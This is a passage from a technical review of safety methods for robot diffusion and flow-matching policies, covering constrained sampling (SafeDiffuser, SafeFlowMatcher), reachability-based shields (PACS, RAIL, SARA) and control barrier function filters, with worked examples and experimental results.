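λ ← max(0, λ + η · violation)

In a small maze, the method reduced the total constraint violation along the planned path from 7.3 to 0.013 and increased the time per denoising step from 1.6 to 1.7 milliseconds. As the number of denoising steps goes to infinity, it provably converges to a locally optimal distribution that meets the constraint on average. A real sampler takes a finite number of steps, so small violations remain.

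### Projection

After each denoising step, projection replaces the unfinished chunk with the closest chunk in the safe set. For a round obstacle, this moves every waypoint inside it straight out to the edge. If the last operation is a projection and the solver succeeds, the final waypoints satisfy the constraint. In Zhang and colleagues' maze tests, no planned path violated the constraints, but each step took 10.7 milliseconds.

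Projection can treat each waypoint separately, which can push neighbouring waypoints to opposite sides of an obstacle. Suppose an obstacle of radius 0.05 m sits at the origin, with a safety margin of 0.01 m. Projection moves a waypoint at (−0.01, 0) to (−0.06, 0), and its neighbour at (0.01, 0) to (0.06, 0). They were 2 cm apart and are now 12 cm apart, with the obstacle between them. The next denoising step may bring them back together, but the next projection separates them again.

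### SafeDiffuser

A barrier condition limits how fast each waypoint may approach the edge of the safe set, instead of moving the waypoint only after it has crossed. The idea comes from control barrier functions (CBFs), which are functions of a system's state. Engineers constrain a CBF's rate of change to keep the system in its safe set. CBFs usually apply to a robot's physical motion, which a later section covers. Xiao and colleagues applied them to the denoising process, treating the unfinished path as the state and progress through denoising as time.

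Their basic algorithm, SafeDiffuser, does the following at each denoising step:

1. Run the ordinary step, including its random noise, to get a proposed path.
2. For each waypoint, compute the proposed velocity v, which is the proposed change divided by the step length Δ.
3. Find the velocities u closest to v for which every waypoint x satisfies ∇b(x) · u + ε(b(x) − γ) ≥ 0.
4. Discard the proposal, move each waypoint by Δ · u from its previous position, and continue with the next step.

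The third operation is a quadratic program (QP), which minimises a squared distance subject to linear inequalities. With a single constraint, the solution is a formula:

u = v + max(0, −∇b · v − ε(b − γ)) · ∇b / |∇b|²

For example, suppose b is the signed distance in metres from the obstacle's edge, with ε = 1 and γ = 0. A waypoint 1 cm outside the obstacle can approach it at no more than 1 cm per unit of denoising time. A waypoint 1 cm inside must move outwards at 1 cm per unit or faster.

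The usual guarantee for a barrier function, forward invariance, needs a safe starting point. Denoising starts from noise, which almost always puts some waypoints inside obstacles. Xiao and colleagues therefore prove a different property, finite-time diffusion invariance, which means that from some denoising step onwards every waypoint is safe and stays safe until sampling ends. The proof follows the shortfall γ − b. Under the condition in step 3, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as an exponential, so after N units of denoising time

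b ≥ γ − (γ − b at the start) · e^(−εN)

Because γ is slightly above zero, b becomes positive before the end, as long as the last term is smaller than γ. The maze experiment used N = 256, ε = 1 and γ = 0.01, which makes the exponential about 10⁻¹¹¹.

This argument treats denoising as continuous, but the program runs it in finite steps. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several robots and derives a version of the argument for finite steps. This version requires short steps and leaves an error proportional to the square of the step length, so a small margin is still necessary.

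### Waypoints trapped at the boundary

The strict condition often produces broken paths. Early in denoising, a waypoint may land to the left of an obstacle while the rest of the path forms on the right. The condition stops the waypoint from crossing the obstacle to rejoin the others, so it ends up at the obstacle's edge, far from the waypoint before it. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap, and every maze path they generated with the strict condition contained at least one.

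Two remedies make traps less common. The relaxed version subtracts a term w · r from the left-hand side of the condition. The solver chooses r, subject to a penalty of r², so waypoints can cross an obstacle while w is large. In the maze, w was 100 for most of the process and 0 for about the last ten steps, when the condition became strict again. This reduced the share of paths with a trap to 46%. The time-varying version starts with a tiny obstacle and grows it to full size, which reduced the share to 47%. Applying the relaxed version only in the last ten steps reduced it to 39%.

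All versions kept the planned waypoints out of the obstacles, with scores of 1.52 to 1.59 against 1.60 for the unconstrained planner. Two simulated legged robots stayed below their ceiling but scored slightly lower than without the constraint (0.31 against 0.35 for one, 0.43 against 0.46 for the other). On a block-stacking task with limits on the arm's joints, the reward rose from 0.65 to 0.93. A general QP solver increased the time per denoising step in the maze from 6 to about 106 milliseconds, or about 27 seconds for all 256 steps. A formula that uses only the two tightest constraints took 7 milliseconds per step.

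### SafeFlowMatcher: predict first, then correct

*Safe Flow Matching* (2025) applied barrier conditions to flow matching. Yang, Jang and Han (2025) later argued in *SafeFlowMatcher* that these conditions should not apply to early samples. The robot never executes those samples, so constraining them does not make it safer and causes traps.

SafeFlowMatcher first generates a complete path with no constraints, usually in a single large Euler step. This path is rough, but its waypoints are in the right order and close to their final positions. The correction phase then starts from it and runs the flow again with the velocity multiplied by α(1 − t), where t runs from 0 to 1. The factor shrinks to zero, which keeps the path from drifting near the end. At each correction step, a QP finds the closest velocity for every waypoint that satisfies

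∇b · u + ε · sign(b − δ) · |b − δ|^ρ + w · r ≥ 0

where δ is a safety margin, ρ is between 0 and 1, and w · r is a temporary relaxation as before.

With ρ = 1, a waypoint approaches the margin exponentially and never reaches it. With ρ below 1, it reaches the margin within (δ − b)^(1−ρ) / (ε(1 − ρ)) after the relaxation ends. For ρ = 0.5, ε = 1 and a shortfall δ − b of 0.04, this is 0.4, so the relaxation has to end before t = 0.6. Yang and colleagues prove that each waypoint then stays beyond the margin. Their proof, like SafeDiffuser's, assumes continuous sampling time and covers each waypoint separately.

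They ran the main methods again in the maze, 100 times each:

| Method | Lowest b for the two obstacles | Score | Paths with a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no constraint | −0.83, −0.78 | 1.57 | 0% |
| Classifier guidance | −1.00, −1.00 | 0.51 | 100% |
| SafeDiffuser, strict | 0.01, 0.01 | 1.44 | 100% |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 0.01, 0.01 | 1.44 | 72% |
| Flow matching, relaxed barrier from the start | 0.01, 0.01 | 1.40 | 12% |
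| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.01, 0.01 | 1.63 | 0% |

The relaxed SafeDiffuser has more traps here than in Xiao and colleagues' tests, partly because Yang and colleagues count any long jump between waypoints as a trap, even away from an obstacle's edge. Much of the improvement seems to come from flow matching itself (fifth row), and the last row shows what the separate prediction phase adds.

SafeFlowMatcher produced a path in 0.023 seconds, compared with 1.208 seconds for SafeDiffuser. Each step takes about 4.7 milliseconds with either method, but SafeFlowMatcher uses 5 steps instead of 256. On block stacking, SafeFlowMatcher got a reward of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for SafeDiffuser.

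### Constricting barrier functions

*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) starts from the finite steps of a real sampler. It loosens the constraint enough to include the initial noise, then tightens it on a fixed schedule. For example, if a waypoint starts 0.01 m from the centre of the obstacle, whose full radius is 0.05 m, the sampler can begin with a radius of 0.01 m and increase it by 0.004 m in each of ten steps. SafeDiffuser's time-varying version also grows the obstacle, but this paper's proof covers finite steps exactly.

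Let h be zero or positive in the safe set, and let r be the amount of loosening, which starts at or above the initial violation and ends at zero. With steps counted down from K to 0, the correction at each step has to ensure that

h(next sample) + r(next step) ≥ (1 − αΔ) · (h(current sample) + r(current step))

where αΔ is at most 1. The sum h + r is not negative at the start, and each step multiplies its lower bound by a number that is not negative either. It therefore never falls below zero. At the last step r is zero, so h cannot be negative and the final sample is safe. The proof works for safe sets of any shape and for every draw of the noise, because the program draws the noise first and then computes the correction. A controller on a physical robot cannot observe a disturbance before acting, and a published theorem that promised certain safety under such random disturbances turned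 out to be wrong, as a later section explains.

The program does not enforce this condition exactly, however. The next sample appears inside h, which is often a curved function, so Gadginmath and colleagues replace h with its tangent to obtain a QP. They give no bound on the violation this approximation can accumulate, but they report zero violations in their experiments. A certifier can catch violations with little computation by evaluating h on the finished sample and refusing to execute it if the value is negative. This check works for any of these methods because it doesn't depend on how the sampler produced the sample.

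Their second theorem, which bounds how far the corrections change the distribution of samples, does not hold as stated. A counterexample is a single step that draws a number from a standard Gaussian, where only numbers of at least 0 are safe. The smallest correction moves every negative draw to 0, so half of all samples are exactly 0. The original distribution gives that value a probability of zero, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence, their measure of the change, is infinite. Their formula gives a bound of 0.25. The proof treats the correction as fixed, although it depends on the noise drawn. This error affects the claim about sample quality but not the safety proof.

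In a robot test, the team took the published diffusion policy for pushing a T-shaped block and required each chunk to stay below a limit on average curvature. Over 100 episodes, the original policy exceeded the limit 14 times per episode on average, and the constrained one never did. Both had a mean reward of 0.92, and the constraint raised sampling time from 47 to 63 milliseconds. This constraint involves only the chunk, but the team notes that avoiding collisions would also require a model of how actions move the robot.

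They also tried image classifiers as h to constrain the content of generated images. The classifiers sometimes rated unsafe samples as clearly safe, so the sampler did not correct them. A learned detector for a sponge near a hot pan could fail in the same way.

### Adding robot dynamics and larger models

A planner that outputs both states and actions can produce a path that no robot could follow, such as one in which the arm jumps sideways between waypoints. Huang, Lederer and colleagues (2025), in *SAD-Flower*, therefore add two requirements to the usual one on positions. Every action has to stay within the motors' limits, and every state has to follow from the previous state and action according to a dynamics model f. They measure the mismatch as

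V = ½ Σ |s(k) − f(s(k−1), a(k−1))|²

and require V to shrink during sampling at a rate that increases without limit as t approaches 1. The same QP handles barrier conditions for the states and actions. To preserve the variety of the samples, the corrections start only after the unconstrained flow has run for a while.

They prove that the finished path meets all three requirements if the QP has a solution at every moment. In a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot, the plans never violated the height or action limits, and V ended at about 0.01, against 0.36 for SafeDiffuser, which also broke the action limits. The reward was 0.93, compared with 1.02 for unconstrained flow matching. A sampling step took 0.06 seconds, about six times as long as without constraints, though an earlier method that solves a harder optimisation problem took 4.24 seconds. The method also worked for a simulated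 hand with a 30-dimensional action. All of this depends on f, and when Huang, Lederer and colleagues learned f from only 0.1% of the hopping data, violations of the height limit returned.

For VLAs, *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* (2026) puts the barrier inside the model's flow-matching steps and combines several constraints into one smooth function. The standard way to do this, a log-sum-exp, is

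h = −(1/β) · log Σ exp(−β hᵢ)

The combined function h is never larger than the smallest hᵢ, so keeping h positive satisfies every constraint. With n constraints, h is at most log(n)/β below the smallest hᵢ, so enforcing this single inequality can be slightly stricter than enforcing each constraint separately.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports results for a similar approach on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated arm tasks with obstacles. The robot avoided collisions in 82.8% of runs and completed the task in 81.6%. Both rates were higher than with the unconstrained model or with a barrier function applied to that model's output one action at a time. But about one run in six still involved a collision, far more than a reader might expect with a barrier condition.

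### A safe sample is not yet a safe motion

After projection, two waypoints lay at (−0.06, 0) and (0.06, 0), on either side of an obstacle of radius 0.05 m. Both are 1 cm clear of the obstacle, so they satisfy the safety condition in every theorem above. But the straight path between them passes through the obstacle's centre, and 10 cm of the 12 cm path lie inside the obstacle.

One remedy is to keep the waypoints further away. If neighbouring waypoints are at most d apart and the obstacle has radius r, a straight segment between them misses it when both are at least

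R = √((r + e)² + (d/2)²)

from the centre, where e is an allowance for errors. With d = 0.12 m and no errors, R is 0.078 m, so the two waypoints above would fail. The arm in the kitchen example moves at up to 1 m/s. With 50 targets a second, d is 0.02 m and R is only 0.051 m, but with 10 targets a second R is 0.071 m. An alternative is to compute the distance from the obstacle to each whole segment, which is easy for round obstacles.

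Real arms also curve between their targets. If the acceleration stays below a, the arm can deviate from the straight segment by up to aT²/8 in the time T between targets, or about 6 mm for 5 m/s² and 0.1 s. In the kitchen example, the robot and the obstacle also have a combined position error of 0.05 m. Adding both to e gives R = 0.117 m at 10 targets a second, more than twice the obstacle's radius. These figures assume a stationary obstacle.

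The papers cover different parts of this list:

- **The path between waypoints.** Xiao and colleagues leave it to a lower-level controller with barrier functions of its own. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Generation with Execution* (2026) brings the sampling steps into line with the robot's motion, which reduces the mismatch at its source.
- **Dynamics.** SAD-Flower includes a model, and suggests tightening the constraints when the model is inaccurate.
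- **The executed command.** Ravish and colleagues run a second filter just before each movement and call it essential to their guarantee.
- **Uncertain positions.** Ravish and colleagues also derive a margin for bounded errors in the predicted positions of other robots.

The braking component PACS allows for both tracking and sensor errors, but it works after sampling.

Zhang and colleagues compared violations in the plan with violations during execution. Their planners produced states, and a second learned network chose the actions to reach them.

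| Method, on a simulated swimming robot | Violation in the plan | Violation in execution |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 8.38 | 1.12 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Projection | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Adjustable push (weight λ) | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The two methods with perfect plans did much worse in execution than the method with slightly imperfect ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the second network, which outputs worse actions when strict constraints make a path look less like the demonstrations. In another test, where a ball had to avoid a moving obstacle, the violation rate was 37.7% with no constraint, 21.9% with SafeDiffuser and 2.2% with the adjustable push. These are small simulations, but they show that a stronger guarantee about samples does not always make the robot move more safely.

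### When to constrain the sampler

Constraining the sampler works best for requirements on the chunk itself, such as smoothness, joint limits or a fixed workspace boundary. A formula can express these exactly, and they don't depend on where a person is. Constraining the sampler also helps the robot get around known, stationary obstacles. A filter that corrects one command at a time may hold the arm at an obstacle's edge, whereas a constrained sampler can redirect the whole chunk while the network keeps the rest of the motion coherent.

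An even simpler method is to sample several chunks and discard the unsafe ones. If half of a policy's chunks are safe, the chance that ten independent draws are all unsafe is about one in a thousand. The method fails when safe chunks are rare. Huang, Lederer and colleagues found that discarding samples left violations in all of their main tasks, because the constraints were new to the model, which seldom satisfied them by chance.

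Correction after sampling is the better basis for a guarantee when people or other moving objects are nearby, because it can use measurements taken after the policy chose its chunk. It also works with policies that do not denoise. *VLSA* (2025), for example, attaches a barrier-based layer to existing VLAs and reports a 59% improvement in obstacle avoidance. In the kitchen example, the person's hand can move after sampling ends, so constraints applied during sampling cannot establish the claim alone. They can still steer chunks away from the pan's rim and the edge of the counter, which can reduce how often a faster safety component has to intervene.

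## Checking each motion by reachability and keeping a stopping manoeuvre ready

The simplest way to correct a dangerous motion after sampling is to stop the arm, provided it starts to brake early enough. One family of methods ensures this by letting the arm begin a motion only after a computer has verified that the arm can stop safely at the end of it. This verified stop is a failsafe manoeuvre, and engineers often call the software that maintains it a shield.

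### One cycle of the shield

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built such a shield for arms controlled by reinforcement learning. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, extended it to permit gentle contact and named the result SARA shield. Römer and colleagues then adapted it to action chunks in PACS. PACS turns each chunk into an intended trajectory, then repeats a short cycle until the next chunk arrives:

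1. Take the next few milliseconds of the intended trajectory and add a complete stop to the end.
2. Measure where the person is.
3. Compute all the space the arm could occupy during this motion, including the stop, and all the space the person could occupy at the same moments.
4. If the two spaces never overlap, execute the next piece of the trajectory and store the new stop.
5. If they overlap at any moment, discard the piece and execute the stop stored in the last successful cycle.

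The cycle continues while the arm is braking or standing still, and the arm resumes its trajectory as soon as a check succeeds.

In Thumm and Althoff's example, the policy makes 5 decisions a second and the shield makes 250 checks a second, while PACS makes 1,000 checks a second. The shield uses a new measurement of the person in every cycle, for instance from a motion-tracking system.

### Enclosing the arm and the person

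Both shields by Thumm and his co-workers represent each body part and each link of the arm as a capsule, a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. Two capsules overlap when the distance between their centre lines is smaller than the sum of their radii, which a computer can check very quickly. In the simplest model of a person, the radius of each capsule grows with the time t since the measurement:

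radius(t) = radius of the body part + measurement error + greatest speed × (t + sensor delay)

At 1.6 m/s, a hand's capsule grows by 0.48 m in 0.3 seconds. PACS also assumes a limit on the hand's acceleration, which makes the capsule smaller because a resting hand needs time to reach full speed.

The arm's motion is easier to predict, but the calculation has to cover every moment between two targets. Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, divide the motion into short intervals and bound each joint separately. If a joint is at angle q, turns at speed ω and never accelerates faster than a, then during the next δ seconds its angle stays within

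q ± (|ω|δ + ½aδ²)

For example, with ω = 1 rad/s, a = 5 rad/s² and δ = 0.01 s, the angle changes by at most 0.01025 rad, which moves the end of a 0.8 m arm by about 8 mm. RAIL combines the ranges of all the joints to enclose each link's swept volume, the space the link passes through. It uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides, unlike ordinary zonotopes. The swept volume would overlap a pole standing between two collision-free targets. These enclosures stay tight because the geometry of seven joints over a hundredth of a second is far simpler than a policy network with hundreds of millions of parameters.

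### The proof by induction

Each check covers only the time until the arm would come to rest, but together the checks protect the person for as long as the system runs. The claim is that at the start tₖ of every cycle k = 0, 1, 2, …, the arm has a stopping manoeuvre available in which it cannot collide with the person while it is still moving, whatever the person does within the assumed limits.

At t₀ the arm is standing still, so its stop is simply to stay there. Now suppose the claim is true at tₖ. If the check succeeds, the arm executes a piece of trajectory that the computer has shown to be free of collisions, and at tₖ₊₁ it has the new stop. If the check fails, the arm follows the stored stop, and at tₖ₊₁ the rest of that stop is still available. The claim is therefore true at tₖ₊₁ in both cases, and by induction it is true in every cycle. (A real computer needs time for the check, so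 it checks the next piece while the arm executes the current one.)

In the second case, the robot relies on a calculation made before the person moved. The calculation is still valid because it included every place the person could reach before the arm came to rest. Under speed and separation monitoring, an arm at rest counts as safe, even if the person then walks into it.

This proof uses the policy only as the source of the proposed trajectory. It covers both proposals that pass the check and proposals that fail, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how likely or how good a proposal is. The guarantee holds for every draw of the policy's noise, for out-of-distribution states, and even for an untrained network.

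The guarantee depends instead on the assumptions about the person. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) replaces the greatest possible speed with a forecast of where an obstacle will go, and uses conformal prediction to set the margin around it. This allows the robot to work closer to the obstacle, but the probability bound requires the obstacle to move in the same way whatever the robot does. A cook who reaches in because the arm has hesitated would break this assumption. A worst-case speed limit already accounts for any reaction below that limit.

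### How far away the hand must be

In the kitchen example, the tool moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 0.2 s to stop after a delay of 0.1 s. The hand can approach at 1.6 m/s throughout those 0.3 s and covers 0.48 m. The tool travels 0.10 m during the delay and another 0.10 m while braking, and the position error adds 0.05 m:

0.48 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.73 m

Halving the tool's speed shortens every part of this sum except the position error.

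| Tool speed | Assumed hand speed | Hand's travel | Tool's travel | Required separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 0.48 m | 0.20 m | 0.73 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.075 m | about 0.45 m |
| Almost zero | 1.6 m/s | 0.16 m | almost zero | 0.21 m |
| 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.20 m | 0.85 m |

If the hand moves at 2 m/s, a shield designed for 1.6 m/s starts to brake too late. The arm needs 0.85 m of separation to stop before contact but has only 0.73 m. In the worst case, the hand meets the tool about a quarter of a second after the hand starts to move, while the tool is still travelling at 0.28 m/s. Many hand movements faster than 1.6 m/s would still end without contact, but the guarantee doesn't cover any of them.

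Papers differ on how fast they assume a person can move. Thumm and Althoff assume 2 m/s, and Thumm and colleagues later assume 1.6 m/s. Both figures come from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, a standard on how far safety equipment must be from a hazard. A certifier should check which speed a given shield uses, since this choice alone changes the kitchen arm's required separation by 12 cm.

When the arm is moving past the person or away from them, a shield that computes the spaces each could reach lets the arm work closer than in this head-on case. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated an arm working in the same area. The simplest rule, stopping whenever anyone was within 1.17 m of the arm's base, let the arm complete 6.8% of the motion it would have made without a safety system. Using reachable sets raised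 this to 59.2% while still ruling out contact with a moving arm.

### Allowing contact at low energy

For tasks that involve contact, SARA shield changes the condition in step 4. An overlap is acceptable if the arm's kinetic energy at that moment is below a limit for the body part it could touch.

For contact between an edged tool and a person's hand, Thumm and colleagues limit the energy to 0.02 J if the hand could be trapped and 0.375 J if it is free to recoil. For an effective mass of 4.3 kg, about that of their arm, these limits correspond to speeds of 0.10 and 0.42 m/s. SARA shield assumes the hand could be trapped unless it can rule this out. It can rule out trapping if the hand cannot reach the table or another part of the arm during the interval being checked, if the gap is wider than the hand, or if the relevant part of the arm is moving away from the surface. In simulations, the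 arm completed about 93% of its motion with this distinction, compared with 82% when the shield treated every contact as trapping. In tests with a force sensor and a pendulum, no measured collision exceeded its limit.

The energy version also has to assume that people do not move into a harmful contact themselves, because a hand's own motion can exceed the energy limit. A hand weighs about 0.6 kg, so at 1.6 m/s it has 0.77 J of kinetic energy, more than the 0.49 J that the framework allows for a blunt contact with the hand. The kitchen claim has to hold for any hand movement up to 1.6 m/s, so the kitchen arm needs the stricter version, in which it stops before contact.

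### RAIL: a shield for stationary obstacles

RAIL applied this approach to diffusion policies a year before PACS. Before the arm executes the first part of a chunk, RAIL checks the volume the arm would sweep through. A separate planner must also find a backup motion that starts where this part ends and brings the arm to rest. If the check fails or the planner finds no backup, the arm follows the previous backup. The planner favours backups close to the motion the policy proposed, but the arm may still leave the policy's path.

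Jung and colleagues tested RAIL in a simulation where an arm picks a can out of a cluttered bin and drops it into another. They ran five versions of the policy for 50 episodes each.

| | Finished the task | Finished it safely | Steps in collision | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy alone | 78% | 58% | 27.2% | 723 |
| With RAIL | 68% | 68% | 0% | 1,385 |

The policy had learned to push other objects aside to reach the can. RAIL did not allow this, so the arm took almost twice as long and failed more often overall, but it succeeded safely more often. With ACT, another kind of imitation policy, safe success instead fell from 62% to 58%. Across policies with different settings, RAIL's effect on safe success ranged from a loss of 18 percentage points to a gain of 16.

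The guarantee has three assumptions that would be hard to meet in the kitchen. The first is that all obstacles stay still. RAIL took 0.42 s to check each plan on the real robot, and a hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.67 m in that time.

The policy computes its next chunk of actions while the arm is still executing the current one, so it needs a prediction of what the robot will observe when the current chunk ends. Jung and colleagues note that this prediction is difficult for policies that work from camera images.

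The third assumption is that the arm's acceleration stays within the limit a used in the swept-volume formula. RAIL takes this limit from the demonstrations and adds a small margin. If the policy commands a sharper movement than any demonstrator made, the arm can leave the volume that the computer checked, so the proof depends on the policy's behaviour. PACS avoids this problem because it computes the arm's trajectory itself and sets its own acceleration limit.

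RAIL had no collisions in the earlier test, but *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) ran it on the same task for 200 episodes and found the arm in collision for 0.8% of time steps. The paper gives no cause. RAIL's proof rules out collisions if its assumptions hold, so either an assumption failed, the software had an error, or the two teams counted contacts differently.

### PACS: braking along the policy's own path

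A failsafe manoeuvre can swerve away from danger or stop on the path the arm was already following. PACS always stops on the path, which engineers call path-consistent braking. The arm passes through the same positions as it would have otherwise, only more slowly. When the person moves away, the arm is still in a position similar to those in the demonstrations, so the policy should be able to continue. Römer and colleagues also give the policy only camera images and joint angles, without joint speeds, so a slow or stationary arm does not produce unusual inputs.

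Earlier shields accepted one target at a time and planned for the arm to stop there. With an action chunk, the arm would have to stop at every target or skip some. PACS computes the fastest smooth trajectory through all the targets the arm is about to execute, within limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes). In three simulated tasks, this raised average success from 44% to 72% when the shield allowed low-energy contact. On a real arm with nobody nearby, a sorting task took 21.7 seconds with PACS, down from 25.2 seconds when the policy's actions were sent directly to the motors.

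The main experiments used a real arm in three tasks:

- **Sorting.** The arm puts red blocks into a box while a person takes green blocks from the same table. No contact is allowed while the arm is moving.
- **Handover.** The arm takes a block from a person's hand. The energy limit is 0.265 J if the hand is free and 0.014 J if it could be trapped.
- **Feeding.** The arm puts a fork with food into a mouth. The limit is 0.001 J, because the fork might hit an eye. For an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg, this means about 2 cm/s.

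Each row of the next table compares 30 rollouts without the shield to 30 with it. SmolVLA is a small VLA that uses flow matching.

| Task and policy | Success without shield | Success with PACS | Time in violation without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

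Every rollout without the shield contained a violation, so the safe success rate was zero in all four rows. With PACS, no rollout contained a violation, and the success rates barely changed. Each safety check took 0.20 milliseconds on average, and each new trajectory took about 5 milliseconds.

Römer and colleagues count a violation whenever contact was possible while the arm had more energy than the limit allowed, whether or not the arm hit anyone. PACS uses the same condition to decide when to brake, so the zero violations show that the shield ran correctly and fast enough, but they do not independently measure harm. The feeding results come from a printed face that has a hole for the mouth and cannot turn, cough or lean forward. The team also tried the task with a real person, but only as a demonstration.

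In the sorting task, the arm succeeded in 80% of rollouts with PACS and 43% with a filter based on a control barrier function, which changes the arm's path to steer it away from the person. Plots of the tool's position show that the barrier filter pushed the arm into regions the demonstrations did not cover, and the policy often failed to recover from them.

In the simulated tasks, average success was 72% with PACS and 4% with the barrier filter. Römer and colleagues describe the advantages as 37% and 68%, but these are differences in percentage points. The 68-point comparison is also slightly unfair, because PACS was allowed low-energy contact and the barrier filter was not. When neither was allowed to touch the obstacle, PACS reached 69%, a lead of 65 points. The barrier filter failed nearly every simulated task, possibly because it suited that set-up badly, so the comparison on the real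 arm is better evidence.

### When the arm stays stopped

Stopping works well around people because they usually move away. But if the cook leaves a bottle in the arm's path, PACS stops the arm in front of it and every later check of the same path fails, so the robot stays safe but doesn't finish its task. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work. In its 2026 comparison, *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* similarly warns that RAIL may lower task success by rejecting unsafe chunks instead of correcting them.

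A robot can avoid an obstacle by sampling several action chunks (short sequences of actions) from its policy and discarding the unsafe ones. Moroncelli and Roveda sample eight, check each one together with a braking manoeuvre, and execute the safe chunk that a learned model rates most likely to succeed. In a simulated pick-and-place task with several kinds of new constraint, the arm completed the task without violating any in 70% to 89% of episodes. With a filter that edited the policy's actions instead, it did so in 37% to 61%.

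Sampling more motions from the policy does not help once the robot has taken a blocked route. In a simulation with a wheeled vehicle, every motion passed the check, but 15% of runs ended with the vehicle stuck in front of a forbidden zone, where braking was the only safe action still available from the policy. Choosing action chunks that left safe options for the next eight decisions reduced the share of stuck runs to 0.4%.

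Moroncelli and Roveda's original method had no stored stop. When none of the eight chunks passed, it edited one and executed it even if the result failed the check. In a task that involved fitting a part onto a peg, violations occurred only in episodes with one of these unverified edits, and in none of the other 554. In another test, with a pedestrian crossing the robot's path, they replaced the edits with the last verified braking manoeuvre, and success rose from 60% to 81%. The robot and the pedestrian still touched 50 times, always after the robot had stopped. All of Moroncelli and Roveda's evidence comes from simulations. *GAMBIT* (2026) uses stored stops in the same way for several robots that share a space, so that each robot still has a safe motion when the others block its way.

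X-Safe shrinks the policy's actions near an obstacle. It samples joint positions around the current one, uses a simulator to find those in collision, and cuts them away with flat boundaries until a statistical test shows that few remain in the region. If the arm can normally move up to 0.015 rad per step in some direction but the safe region ends after 0.006 rad, X-Safe scales every action in that direction to 40% of its size, so the arm slows down as it approaches the obstacle. If the test does not pass in time, the arm moves towards the centre of the region.

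On the can-picking task, the arm with X-Safe succeeded in 66% of episodes and was in collision for 0.04% of time steps. It succeeded in 73% of episodes with the policy alone and 53% with RAIL. When Beaudin and colleagues replaced the move towards the centre with a stop, success fell to 44% because the arm got stuck close to obstacles. In tests on a real arm with an obstacle in its way, the arm hit something in all 25 runs with the policy alone and succeeded in 52%. With X-Safe, the arm hit nothing and succeeded in 44%.

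The guarantee is much weaker than a shield's. With 99.5% confidence, at most 2% of the safe region's volume is actually in collision. This limits the chance of a collision only if the action is equally likely to land anywhere in the region. A policy that always heads for the same corner could hit an object there every time, so the risk again depends on the policy's distribution of actions. The experiments also used too few samples for the stated confidence. They used 1,024, but the paper's formula, 2 ln(1/δ)/(ετ²), requires about 2,120 with the listed values δ = 0.005, ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.5. X-Safe also assumes that obstacles rarely move, and it leaves safety around people to future work.

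The arm can also plan a way around the obstacle before it moves. *Train-Once Plan-Anywhere Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Diffusion Trees* (Hassidof, Jurgenson and Solovey, 2025) presents DiTree, a search method that uses a generative policy to build a tree of possible motions from the starting state. In each round, the search picks a state in the tree, the policy proposes actions from there, and a model of the robot simulates them. A collision checker discards any branch that hits an obstacle, so every path the search returns is free of collisions in the model, whatever the policy proposed. The policy sometimes receives a random intermediate goal instead of the real one. *Optimizing H-Graph Hybridization for Diffusion-Guided RRT* (2026) explains that this helps the search avoid local minima.

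Hassidof and colleagues prove that if a path with some room for error exists, the search finds a path within k random samples with probability at least 1 − ae^(−bk), where a and b are positive constants. The proof requires the policy to have some chance of producing any possible action, and they show that common diffusion and flow-matching models do. In 15 tests on maps absent from training, a simulated car using the search reached its goal in 73% of attempts, compared with 46% for the policy alone and 47% for the better of two conventional planners.

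In one narrow corridor, DiTree succeeded in only 10% of attempts, while the other methods succeeded every time. Most of the states in its tree were free of collisions, but the car could no longer steer from them to the goal without hitting something. DiTree checks each branch for collisions but doesn't check that the robot could stop at the end of it.

DiTree needs a complete map of the obstacles and an accurate model of the robot, and Hassidof and colleagues' version works only in two dimensions. When it found a path for the car, the search took 23 seconds on average. A kitchen arm could use such a search to find a way around the bottle, but it would still need a shield while it moved, because a cook's hand can cross the counter in the time a search takes.

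## Correcting actions with control barrier functions

A filter based on a control barrier function (CBF) changes the policy's action by the smallest amount that keeps the robot safe. Near a bottle, the arm may slow down, slide past or back away, whereas a shield that brakes would leave it stopped there. The filter applies the CBF condition to the command sent to the motors, while SafeDiffuser applied it to an unfinished path during denoising.

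### The barrier condition and the nearest safe action

Control engineers often describe a robot by ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change and u is the command. The term f(x) gives the motion without a command, and g(x) gives the effect of the command. As before, h(x) is zero or positive only in the safe set. It is a CBF if, in every safe state, the robot has at least one available command that satisfies

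∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α · h(x)

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. The gain α is positive, so h can fall quickly well inside the safe set but cannot fall at all on its edge.

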